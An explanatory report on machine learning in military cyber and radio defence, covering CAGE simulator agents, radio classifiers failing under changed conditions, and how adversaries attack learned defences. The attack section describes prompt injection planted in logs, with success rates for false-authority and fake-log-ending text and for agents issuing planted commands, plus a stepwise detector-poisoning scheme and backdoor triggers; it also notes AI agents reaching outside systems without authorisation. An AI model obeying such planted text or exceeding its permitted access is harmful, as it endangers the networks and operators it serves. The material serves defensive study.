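A cyber defence agent must choose actions, often several in a row, whereas a classifier only has to label events. The best-known public tests of such agents are the CAGE challenges, which run in a simulator called CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. Training on a real network would disrupt its users, and even a realistic copy is slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a virtual network with few computers on which one training episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years. Researchers therefore train agents in fast simulators, and any difference between the simulator and the real network could cause failure.

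In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender never sees the true state of the network. At each step it receives a row of ones and zeros, with a fixed group of positions for each computer. These observations include false alarms and miss some attacks. A third agent imitates ordinary users and sets off some of the false alarms. The defender then chooses one of its 145 actions. Kiely and colleagues explain that the remove action fails once the attacker has full control of a machine, although the restore action still works, and that some decoys have no effect on some operating systems.

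The organisers tested each defender against three scripted attackers. B-line is given details of the network in advance and goes straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The third does nothing, to test whether the defender can recognise when the network is not under attack. Games lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the final score was the sum of the average penalties for each combination of attacker and game length, with zero being perfect. A defender that did nothing scored −3,112, one that acted at random scored −2,016, and a simple written rule that only restored machines scored −824. The organisers' own basic learned agent scored −95.

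Wolk and colleagues at Apple built six defenders using Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their best defender combined 37 models that voted on each action. It scored −57.14 and came second to a team from Cardiff University, which scored −54.57. The winning agent identified which attacker it faced, then switched to a model trained against that attacker. Kiely and colleagues list the winner as a combination of learned models and a rule-based component, so the result does not simply show that learning beat written rules.

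These scores are impressive for the network the agents trained on. Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that received no false alarms, missed no attacks and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, almost exactly what the Cardiff team's agent scored with noisy observations.

### Changed networks

Wolk and colleagues then tested their six agents, without retraining, on three altered versions of the network. In one, they swapped the names of four user computers, which changed the operating system behind each name and the order in which an attacker would find the machines. In another, they swapped two servers. In the third, they kept the machines the same but added routes from the user computers to the servers.

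| Defender | Original network | User computers swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 37 models | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Vote of 7 models | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Model trained on varied games in sequence | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Similar training, with an added representation of the actions | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
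| Single tuned model | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Separate models for action and target | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The best agent on the original network lost about three times as many points after either swap. According to the paper's abstract, all the approaches did worse in unfamiliar environments, but in its results the defender with separate models for action and target did 2.3 per cent better when the researchers added routes. That defender had started from by far the lowest score. The single tuned model rose from fifth of the six on the original network to first after the user computers were swapped, so a buyer who chose by the original scores would have picked the wrong agent for that network.

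Much of the damage comes from how the agents receive information. Each position in the row of ones and zeros belongs to one named computer, so an agent learns habits for that machine. When a server has a different operating system, the decoy the agent learned to plant there no longer works. The B-line attacker benefited most from the mismatch. In 100-step games, swapping the user computers raised the best agent's loss against it from 11.5 points to 54.5. The extra 43 points exceed the penalty for four successful disruptions of the operational server.

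This weakness may be partly fixable. Wolk and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents coped much better with new networks when they saw summaries, such as the percentage of computers under attack, instead of a list of named machines. The results are therefore stronger evidence against describing a network as a list of named machines than against learned defence in general.

The written rule scored within a few per cent of its original result on all three networks, because it responded only to the latest alert and had learned nothing about particular machines. But a force that chose the rule for its stability would have got a far weaker defence, since the rule originally scored −824 and even the worst learned agent on the worst network scored −256.

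Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps less realistic than the added routes, since defenders usually know some facts about each computer but may not know every path between them. They may be right about a well-run office, but a headquarters that moves often and replaces damaged equipment with whatever is in stock could be more likely to have an inaccurate record of its machines.

### An unfamiliar attacker

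In another test, Wolk and colleagues kept the original network but replaced the attacker, Meander, with RandomMeander, which wasted many turns attacking machines it already controlled. It was less effective against simple defences. Over 100 steps, a defender that did nothing lost 794 points to it, compared with 972 to Meander, and the written restore rule also did better against RandomMeander.

Five of the six learned defenders did worse. The 37-model agent's loss rose from 19.5 to 26.8 points and the single tuned model's from 22.8 to 37.5. The exception was again the agent with separate models for action and target, whose loss fell from 57.9 to 42.1. Wolk and colleagues suggest that this agent was less closely fitted to the behaviour of each training attacker.

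RandomMeander probably did well because it was less predictable and would go back for machines it had lost, which the agents had never seen an attacker do. The best agent's extra loss was only about seven points, less than the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. The result is still worrying because the agents struggled with a clumsier opponent. A capable intruder who behaved in an unfamiliar way might do much more harm, even without knowing anything about the model.

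The agents chose actions quickly enough in these tests. The slowest needed about 28 milliseconds per choice, so it could make 100 decisions in less than three seconds. On a real network, the actions themselves would take longer.

### Later challenges and real networks

CAGE Challenge 3 used a simulated radio network of drones that relay messages for one another, with a defender on each drone. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) used the challenge to compare an expert-written strategy with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The expert-written strategy did better at first. The learned agents improved when the researchers gave them more useful observations, let them learn from the expert-written strategy and designed the reward more carefully. Teams that mixed expert-written and learned defenders got the best results. These results come from a simulation, but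 they suggest that a learned agent should have to beat a good expert-written defence, as well as the weak restore rule from the earlier challenge, before anyone adopts it.

CAGE Challenge 4, which opened in 2024, divides a larger military network among five defending agents and varies the number of computers from game to game. An agent cannot rely on memorising one layout, which addresses part of the weakness that Wolk and colleagues found. But the attackers and users are still programs written for the simulator, and real people are likely to behave in ways its designers did not think of.

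Language-model agents may cope better with a renamed server because they can read a description of the network instead of a fixed row of numbers. But they can also misread a log, state a cause that the evidence does not support, or answer the same question differently when asked again. Their reports are fluent even when they are wrong, so a tired analyst may find a wrong report harder to spot than a wrong label.

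The US Army now runs agents on its own part of the Defense Department's network, which is a more realistic trial than any simulator. MeriTalk reports that people retrain the agents when they perform poorly. Each retraining can change how an agent behaves on tasks it used to do well, so good earlier results may not apply to the retrained agent. Army Cyber Command's public statements include no error rates or comparisons with unaided analysts doing the same work.

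In 2026, AI agents that leading laboratories were testing reached outside systems without authorisation. The Vanguard USA mentions this as a source of concern about the Army's plans. An agent that stays within its permitted network can still disconnect the wrong computer.

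## Why do radio models fail outside the conditions they were trained in?

Intrusion detectors lose accuracy when network traffic changes, and radio models have a similar weakness. A received signal carries traces of its transmitter, the path it took and the receiver. A neural network may learn to rely on these traces because they help it score well in training, and its accuracy then falls when the equipment or location changes, even if no enemy is deliberately altering signals.

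### From IQ samples to a predicted modulation

A modulation classifier typically takes in about a thousand IQ samples at a time. Software rescales them so that strong and weak signals have the same size. The network's first layers slide small filters along the samples and respond to local patterns, such as a sudden jump in phase. Later layers combine these responses, and the last layer gives a score to each modulation on the network's list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

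pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the score for modulation k, and n is the number of modulations on the list. With three modulations and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 79, 11 and 11 per cent, so the classifier reports the first.

Training adjusts the filters to make the correct label more probable, but nothing in the procedure separates the modulation from everything else in the recording. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, describe the received samples X as the result of three successive distortions:

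X = g(h(f(s)))

The transmitter is meant to send a signal s, but its hardware changes the signal first (f), for example when an amplifier flattens the highest peaks. The path through the air (h) adds noise and delayed copies of the signal reflected from buildings or hills. The receiver's amplifier and converter distort the result again (g).

If every training example of one modulation came from a radio that transmits slightly off frequency, the network could learn to recognise the frequency error instead of the modulation. It would then score perfectly until a different radio used the same modulation. A network trained on simulated data may instead rely on fine details that real hardware blurs.

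### The CorteXforge experiment

CorteXforge is software that turns a written scenario into real transmissions on a French radio testbed and labels the recordings automatically. Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) used it to measure how well a classifier trained on simulated signals performs on real ones. France's defence innovation agency supported the work.

Researchers trained a network on RadioML2018.01A, a widely used synthetic dataset with 24 modulations. They tested the unchanged network on ModForge, a set of almost three million recordings of the same modulations sent over the air. Four software-defined radios took turns, with three transmitting and one receiving. Every radio sent every modulation, so no modulation was tied to one transmitter's hardware.

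The network's accuracy averaged 61.4 per cent on synthetic test data. It exceeded 90 per cent for strong signals, but the average includes signals in noise a hundred times stronger than themselves. On the over-the-air recordings, accuracy fell to 23.2 per cent. Guessing would score about 4 per cent, so some of the training still helped, but the network gave many different modulations the same few labels.

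On the synthetic data, accuracy rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. On the real recordings, it showed no clear improvement as signals grew stronger. Neither noise alone nor a larger share of weak signals in the real recordings can explain the drop, because the strongest real signals would then have scored close to the 90 per cent that strong synthetic signals did. Moving closer to a transmitter or fitting a better antenna may therefore not make the labels more reliable for an operator. Joly and colleagues did not separate the effects of hardware, reflections and differences in how the signals in the two datasets were generated, so the result does not show which a designer should deal with first.

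Joly and colleagues then continued training the network on real recordings, using between 0.1 per cent and all of the ModForge training set. They kept one receiver out of training for testing. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings. The network that had started on synthetic data did at least as well with every amount of real data, and its advantage was greatest when real recordings were few. If each receiver supplied an equal share of the data, the smallest training set had about 1,900 recordings, or roughly 80 per modulation. They plot the recovered accuracy on a graph but give no percentages.

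All the recordings, including those from the receiver kept for testing, came from one shielded room of 180 square metres, with little outside interference and no moving vehicles. A retrained network that did well there could still fail in a town or a forest. But accuracy collapsed even in this room, which was an easy environment by military standards. The experiment covers only one network design and one synthetic dataset, and a more realistic simulation might have prepared the network better.

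### Better simulations and altered recordings

Two earlier studies reached different conclusions about how well simulated training data prepares a model for real radio signals. Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems*, used signals that Virginia Tech had recorded outdoors over four months. Their simulated training data varied the noise, frequency error and sampling rate but did not include the effects of travelling through the air. Networks trained on it were generally at most twice as accurate on the outdoor recordings as random guessing, which means about 20 per cent accuracy with ten classes.

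In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, Scholl (2022) trained networks on synthetic data alone to recognise 20 types of shortwave signal, including Morse code and radio fax, and tested them on real transmissions picked up by a receiver at the University of Twente. Networks trained on clean synthetic signals reached an accuracy of a little over 40 per cent. As Scholl added more kinds of distortion to the training data, accuracy rose to as much as 95 per cent on strong signals. The additions that made the most difference were frequency errors, a wide range of noise levels, the effect of the receiver's filter, and fading, in which the signal's strength varies along its path.

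The simulated path and filter probably explain much of the gap between the two results. Scholl's task was also easier in some respects, because engineers have standard models of how shortwave signals travel and many of the 20 signal types differ in speed or structure as well as modulation. All the test signals came through one receiver, so the 95 per cent result does not show how well the model would work with a different one.

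Data augmentation starts from real recordings and makes altered copies of them, for example with added noise or a shifted frequency. Clark and colleagues made ten copies of each recording in two to four days. They then estimated how many examples per class a network would need to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the outdoor signals:

| Training data | Three classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 6.7 million | 184.5 million |
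| With copies altered by measured amounts | 3.9 million | 331.6 million |
| With copies altered by assumed amounts | 11.2 million | 609.1 million |

Augmentation is attractive because collecting the real recordings for ten classes would take about three years of continuous reception, but each altered copy helps less than a new recording in the harder task. Altering the noise or frequency of a recording also can't reproduce reflections from terrain where nobody has recorded. The estimates for ten classes are only a rough guide because they extend far beyond the roughly two million recordings per class that the researchers had.

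### Retraining and domain adaptation

If a unit can collect labelled signals where it operates, it can retrain the model there. In *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers*, Safak, Demirel and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-class network at 915 MHz on two radios that shared a clock. They then removed the shared clock, moved to 4 GHz and retrained the network at five distances in turn. It scored between 91.8 and 93.7 per cent, but each score was measured at the distance where they had just retrained it, and the longest distance was 75 centimetres.

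The network scored highest when the antennas were deliberately misaligned. Safak and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the network had received more retraining by then. Some of the errors arose because the labels gave the same signal pattern two names. At 25 centimetres, the network labelled 4,282 of 6,000 QPSK recordings as 4-QAM, which is another name for the same four-point pattern.

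Enemy signals arrive without labels. Domain adaptation tries to work without them by combining labelled examples from the old conditions with unlabelled ones from the new. In the domain-adversarial version, a second network learns to tell which conditions a signal came from. Training changes the classifier's internal features to make this harder, in the hope that they will depend only on the modulation.

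The gains from domain-adversarial adaptation can be small. In *Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability*, Shahriar (2025) tested the method on simulated signals with five modulations, moving between channels with and without a strong direct path. At sampling rates of up to 100 MHz, the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.25 percentage points to a gain of 3.06. At 500 MHz and 1 GHz, adaptation never helped, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 41.3 to 20 per cent, the level expected from random guessing.

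Even the small gains may overstate how well the method works, because Shahriar compared the adapted network with a smaller one. Shahriar also used accuracy under the new conditions to decide when to stop training, which requires labels that a unit intercepting enemy signals would not have.

### Why radio fingerprints drift

Radio fingerprinting models identify a transmitter by its small imperfections, but the signal path and the receiver also distort the signal. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) requires a usable fingerprint to stay consistent for one device as conditions vary and to remain distinct from the fingerprints of other devices. A test on known devices in one set of conditions mainly checks the second requirement.

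Temperature alone can be enough to make a fingerprint drift. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, recorded 12 Bluetooth devices of the same type for 20 minutes after switching them on. The devices warmed from about 30°C to 56°C, which changed the frequency of their oscillators, one of the main features in a fingerprint. The researchers trained networks on the first three minutes and tested them on later signals. The table gives the approximate accuracy to which each method fell:

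| Method | Same location | New location, with metal blocking the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40% | 20% |
| Frequency and phase offsets removed first | 90% | 60% |
| Device's temperature given to the network | 97% | 92% |

The best method requires each device to measure its own temperature and transmit it. A force could build that into its own radios, but an enemy's radios won't transmit their temperature. Removing the frequency and phase offsets doesn't require the transmitter to send anything extra, and it recovered much of the loss at the original location.

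Other changes can reduce accuracy just as much. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell from 85 to 9 per cent when the training and test signals came from different environments, and a loss of about 20 per cent from a small change in the receiver's hardware. The paper proposes recording the same transmitter with the old and new receivers, then training a small network to convert one receiver's signals into the other's. This method exceeded 90 per cent accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, but only in simulation.

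Comparisons between days are harder to interpret because more than the date usually changes. In *Supervised Device Charting with CSI Measurements from Commercial 5G NR User Equipments* (2026), the error rate for five phones rose from 0.55 per cent on the day of training to 12.94 per cent the next day. By then the phones were in different positions and part of the receiving equipment was wired differently. A military unit that moved overnight would make at least as many changes.

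A model may also recognise a type of hardware when its users think it recognises an individual radio. Han (2026) grouped 134 Wi-Fi radios by chipset generation in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* and compared this grouping with 999 random groupings with the same group sizes. For radios not used in training, the signals matched the chipset grouping better than any of the random ones. Radios of the same generation may also have shared positions in the laboratory, so hardware may not be the only cause.

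In a separate set of 122 radios of one model, Han found at least 3.3 of the 6.9 bits of information needed to identify an individual radio, roughly enough to narrow the choice to 12. But each radio was recorded in a single session, so some of that information may come from the session rather than the radio. Telling apart the radios of an enemy brigade that uses a single model would be difficult for the same reason.

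The problem extends to radars. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), supported by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios bought in one batch for *BladeSEI*. Their best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 at 25 decibels but close to chance at 0 decibels. The training and test pulses came from the same session and receiver channel. The dataset also contains recordings from the next day and from heated transmitters, but White and colleagues have left testing on these to future work.

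Some fingerprints do last. *OrbID* (2025) found that fingerprints of Orbcomm satellites worked less well after the first day but did not decline further over about two months. In *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026), three networks identified six transmitters with 88 to 94 per cent accuracy about a week after the last training recordings. All 12 receivers in the test had supplied training data, and the paper attributes the accuracy more to that variety than to the design of the networks.

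Changing the form of the network's input can help too. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) replaced raw IQ samples with a spectrogram, which shows how a signal's power is spread over frequency and time. The spectrogram and a network trained to compare pairs of signals together kept accuracy above 85 per cent on every receiver tested, including some absent from training, while raw IQ samples gave unstable results.

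### Signals and transmitters the model has never met

A classifier gives even a new kind of signal one of its existing labels, because the softmax probabilities across those labels always add up to 100 per cent. If such a signal produced the scores 2, 0 and 0 from the earlier example, the classifier would report the first modulation at 79 per cent. An operator could treat any result below a set threshold as unknown, but a threshold of 70 per cent would not catch this error.

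One alternative is to train a network to judge whether two signals are of the same type. In *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, Henneke and Kurth (2025) trained networks on 1,000 invented radio protocols. The networks converted each signal into 128 numbers, which were similar for signals of the same protocol. Henneke and Kurth then tested the networks on 880 real signals of 18 types, none of which had appeared in training. Many of these signals came from drone controllers.

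The best method in the test found an average of 58 per cent of the pairs that belonged together, with false matches limited to one in every 10,000 pairs of different types. At the same limit, a classical method based on patterns that repeat at regular intervals in a signal found 24 per cent, and standard statistical features found 12 per cent. An analyst could use such matches to group unfamiliar signals before anyone has named them. However, the best method still missed about four matching pairs in ten, even though the signals in this test were strong.

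The classical features did better in a second test, in which Henneke and Kurth trained classifiers on some of the real signals. A neural network that took the repeating patterns as input outperformed the classifier built on the 128 numbers. Such hybrids may therefore be a good choice when labelled real signals are available, but the 128 numbers are more useful for new signal types that nobody has examples of.

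Unknown transmitters cause similar problems in fingerprinting. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) tested whether a system could identify known devices and reject unknown ones after a change of receiver. In its best setting, accuracy on known devices was 81.25 per cent on a different day, against 81.53 per cent on the same day. But with some pairs of receivers, the system accepted many unknown devices. In the experiment with 5G phones, the system represented an iPhone left out of training as similar to another iPhone of the same model. A system guarding a military network could similarly admit a captured or purchased radio because it resembles an authorised one.

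### Learned receivers

A learned receiver takes over part of the work of recovering the message itself. In a 5G system, each received value Y is related to the transmitted value X by

Y = HX + W

where H is the effect of the path and W is noise. The transmitter regularly sends pilots, values that the receiver already knows. If a pilot of 1 arrives as 0.5, the receiver estimates H as 0.5, so a later value of −0.5 probably started as −1. A conventional receiver makes this estimate, corrects the data for it, and calculates how likely each bit is to be a one or a zero. A decoder then uses these likelihoods to correct errors.

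*Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) describes a network that computes bit likelihoods directly from the received values and rough pilot estimates, and leaves the decoder unchanged. The network learns from a computer model of how signals travel at one site, so it seems better suited to a fixed base station than to a headquarters that moves every few days.

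DeepRx, an influential earlier design, also replaces the separate steps with one network. According to *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026), a publicly available version was trained on simulated channels with Doppler shifts of up to 500 Hz. Doppler shift is the change in frequency caused by movement. At 3.3 GHz, a vehicle approaching the receiver at about 160 kilometres an hour would produce a shift of 500 Hz, so a faster helicopter could easily take the receiver outside its training conditions. According to the same paper, researchers usually test learned receivers only under the conditions they were trained in.

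Failures here are easier to notice than a wrong modulation label, because 5G data blocks carry a checksum. The receiver can usually detect a wrongly decoded block and request it again. The link slows down or drops, but the receiver is unlikely to pass on a corrupted order as correct.

A hybrid receiver, which can switch between a neural and a conventional receiver, can limit the harm when the neural one fails on unfamiliar channels. *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (2025) reports simulations in which a learned receiver failed on one unfamiliar type of channel, with both a simple modulation and a more complex one. The hybrid added a second learned component to choose between the two receivers. In one scenario, it chose the neural receiver when the signal was weak and the conventional one when it was strong. On channels similar to the training data, it always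 chose the neural receiver. Because this component also learned from examples, it could choose wrongly on a channel unlike any of them.

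## How can an adversary exploit learned cyber defences?

An adversary can attack a learned defence through the files and traffic it examines, the data it learns from, the supplier that delivers it or the text it processes. If the defence can act on its own, an adversary may also make it shut down the network it protects. Researchers have demonstrated several of these attacks in laboratories and simulations. There is much less public evidence that intruders use them, and many intruders do not need them because they can get in with a stolen password.

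### Disguising software and traffic

An evasion attack changes a malicious input until the detector scores it as harmless. If the input is an image, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how the score responds to each pixel, and then adjust thousands of pixels slightly to lower the score. The image still looks like the original.

Software and network traffic leave much less room, because the altered version still has to work. The attacker needs an input x′ that meets two conditions:

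score(x′) < t, and x′ still does its job

An attacker who alters a program or network traffic to evade a learned detector has to keep it working. Changing one byte of a program's instructions can make it crash, and changing one byte of a packet can make the receiving computer discard it. Attackers therefore tend to add material that has no effect, such as unused data at the end of a file, or to change things they don't care about, such as timing. Even then, a change that hides one sign of an attack can create another. For example, an intruder who pads packets to give them a normal average size also increases the total volume of traffic, which may look suspicious.

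Evading a detector can also slow an intruder down. Suppose an intruder wants to copy 20 gigabytes from a headquarters server, and the detector flags any computer that sends over 500 megabytes more than usual in a night. The intruder would need 40 nights to copy the data without exceeding that limit. The detector would miss the theft, but defenders would have those 40 nights to notice the intrusion some other way.

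An attacker who tests disguises on the target network risks discovery, so a careful attacker buys the same security product and tests them privately. Red teams, which organisations hire to attack them as a test, keep collections of tricks that work against particular products. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes using language models to reverse-engineer such products faster. A force that defends itself with commercial products therefore makes it easier for enemies to rehearse their attacks. However, many of these tricks exploit ordinary software rather than a learned model.

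Developers can train a detector on disguised samples, but this mainly protects it against the disguises they thought of. Comparing network traffic with records from individual computers is harder to evade, because the intruder has to look normal in both. Intruders who use an administrator's own tools, a technique called living off the land, can do this without calculating how to fool the detector.

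### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

An anomaly detector on a live network has to update its idea of normal, or it will raise more and more false alarms as the network changes. An intruder who is already inside can exploit the updates. Suppose a detector keeps a running average m of how much data a computer sends each night, and updates it with the latest amount x:

new m = 0.9m + 0.1x

A detector might keep a running average of how much data a computer sends each night and raise an alert when a night's total is more than 20 per cent above that average. If the computer normally sends 100 megabytes, an intruder can have it send just under 120 on the first night, which raises the average to about 102. By staying just under the limit every night, the intruder raises the average by about 2 per cent a night, so it doubles in 35 nights and grows tenfold in about 116. The detector would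 then accept more than a gigabyte a night.

A simple defence is to also compare new traffic with a frozen copy of the original average. In this example, that comparison would raise an alert on the second night, when the intruder sent about 122 megabytes. It would also raise one whenever the unit's legitimate traffic grew by a fifth, so somebody would have to check and refresh the frozen copy. An intruder who knew about the copy could still send an extra 20 megabytes a night indefinitely, so the defence only limits the theft.

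Detectors and agents that learn from human corrections are harder to poison this way. US Army Cyber Command's staff show an agent the right method after it makes a mistake, so an intruder would have to mislead the staff too. The staff could still wrongly conclude that a hostile event was harmless and teach the agent to ignore similar ones.

### Backdoors and tampered software

A force that downloads a model or a software library has to trust everyone who could have altered it. To plant a backdoor in a malware classifier, someone at the supplier could add training files that contain a chosen pattern and are labelled "benign". The classifier would still learn from the rest of the data to recognise malware, but it would treat files containing the pattern as benign.

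Ordinary tests would be unlikely to find the trigger. If it is one particular value of a four-byte field, it is one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, so a million test files with random values in that field would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it.

An attacker may not need to alter the model. A tampered library can run hostile code, and tampered instructions can misdirect a language-model agent. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Attackers inserted a prompt into a code-editor extension, instructing the assistant to delete stored data, shut down cloud servers and remove user accounts.

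Digital signatures help against tampering in transit, but if the supplier's own copy was compromised before signing, the signature will still be valid. Retraining on trusted data may weaken a backdoor, but it can also leave it intact, because the new data never contains the trigger. A force could run two models from unrelated suppliers and investigate when they disagree, at roughly twice the cost. Research designs often don't address compromised suppliers. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model investigates intrusions, excludes compromise of the model's provider from its threat model. That is reasonable for a research project, but a military buyer has to consider that risk.

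### Instructions planted in logs

A security log records what outsiders send, often word for word. Anyone who contacts a public web server chooses the address they request and the name their browser reports, and the server may write both into its log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* therefore treats the log as text that the adversary partly writes. Support tickets and web pages can also carry planted text, so an outsider can attempt prompt injection without breaking in first.

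Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sets of 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and asked it to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They planted a sentence in each malicious entry but, despite the paper's title, did not corrupt any training data.

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims to speak for a security administrator were much more effective, and so was text that imitated the end of a log followed by a final verdict. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded under four arrangements:

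| Defence | False authority, when labelling | Imitated log ending, when summarising | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, with answers limited to fixed choices | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are because they include attacks that almost always fail, whereas an attacker would choose one that works. The defence with the lowest average attack success rate did worse against false authority than simply marking the fields did. Most of the misled summaries didn't call the activity "benign". They left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a supervisor who searched for wrong labels would miss them.

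These figures come from one older model and artificial logs, and may soon be out of date. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time when it labelled without defences, but the real model never obeyed them. However, the attackers in their tests could not watch the model's answers and try again, as a patient intruder might.

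The most harm GPT-4o-mini could do in that experiment was to give bad advice. Shah tested agents that could issue commands, using 32 attacks hidden in realistic cloud logs and other records. Each of the eight models faced every attack five times, and the test equipment intercepted the commands before they could do harm. When told to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in 19.4 per cent of trials it issued a different command that Shah classed as dangerous.

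Telling the models only to report their findings reduced the rate to below 2 per cent for every model except Llama, which still obeyed in 30 per cent of trials. When it was free to act, Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so part of its problem was a tendency to issue such commands whatever the logs contained. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant.

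None of the commercial filters for planted instructions caught more than one of the 32 attacks, although they recognised the same text outside a log. Filters that do better against a fixed set of attacks may still fail when the attacker adapts. Shah cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who tested eight defences and beat all of them by adapting the attacks to each one. Shah therefore puts more weight on limiting which commands an agent can issue than on teaching it to spot malicious text.

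The US Army is exposed in the same way wherever it uses a language model to read its logs. GuardianGPT, which answers operators' questions about network data, might give a misleading summary if an adversary planted text in that data. The Army has not published any tests of this.

### Attackers trained against learned defenders

An attacker can learn how reinforcement-learning defenders tend to behave. Most tests of these defenders have used scripted attackers that never adapt, as in the early CAGE challenges. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to beat particular defenders in two simulators, CAGE Challenge 4 and CyberWheel.

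Their system first summarises the records of earlier games. A planning model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, then proposes a strategy, and another model turns it into a program. The program plays a whole game against the defender, and the result becomes the reward for training the planner. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of five defenders. They compared it with each simulator's scripted attacker and with an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker that used no language model. Lower scores are worse for the defender:

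| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary learned attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4, independent agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel, single agent | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

On average, the losses of the four CAGE 4 defenders grew by 628 per cent, to about seven times their losses against the scripted attacker. The graph-based defender had the largest proportional increase although it was built to cope with unfamiliar network layouts, so coping with a new layout evidently does not prepare a defender for a new opponent. In CyberWheel, the trained attacker learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. The ordinary learned attacker did slightly more damage there, so the language model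 was not essential to the result.

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) tested a different attacker, which combined a language model with a reinforcement-learning controller. The language model set a goal every 20 steps, such as taking over a particular machine, and the controller chose the action at each step. They tested it against what they call the strongest published defender for CAGE 4, as an example of an automated security-response system. The US Military Academy and DARPA supported the work.

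Over 200 games, the best version of the combined system took over at least one machine in every game. The best language model working alone did so in 30 per cent of games, and eight of the 14 language models tested never did. Reinforcement learning alone also never succeeded, because it kept repeating one scouting action. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rewards for the combined system and did not tune them for the controller on its own.

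Taking one machine in a game of up to 500 steps is a weak test of an attacker. The quickest route from finding a machine to disrupting it takes about ten steps, so the attacker has many chances. A captured office computer may also matter little. The comparison omits the simulator's scripted attacker, so it is unclear how often a simple opponent would have passed the same test. Trident's scores are more informative about damage because they count disruption over the whole game.

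Both attackers had played thousands of practice games against the defender they were going to face, and a real enemy may not have that practice. An intelligence service might get it by stealing a copy of the defender or buying the same product, but it would also need a good imitation of the network.

The natural defence is to train defenders against attackers that also learn. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) proposes giving simulated attackers new actions, such as stealthier break-ins, letting them learn to use these, and then retraining the defender. This should better prepare the defender for new tactics, but only those the designers have added to the simulator.

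### Provoking a defender into causing an outage

An attacker can also exploit automatic response by making accounts or machines look compromised, so that the defence disables them. This might let an intruder shut down a headquarters that they could not have shut down directly.

A laboratory test demonstrated this for user accounts. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examined a Microsoft Defender feature that contains attacks automatically. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes the set-up. Enriquez built a small network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder working by hand through several of them. Defender identified an attack with high confidence and disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, which left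 nobody able to use the domain.

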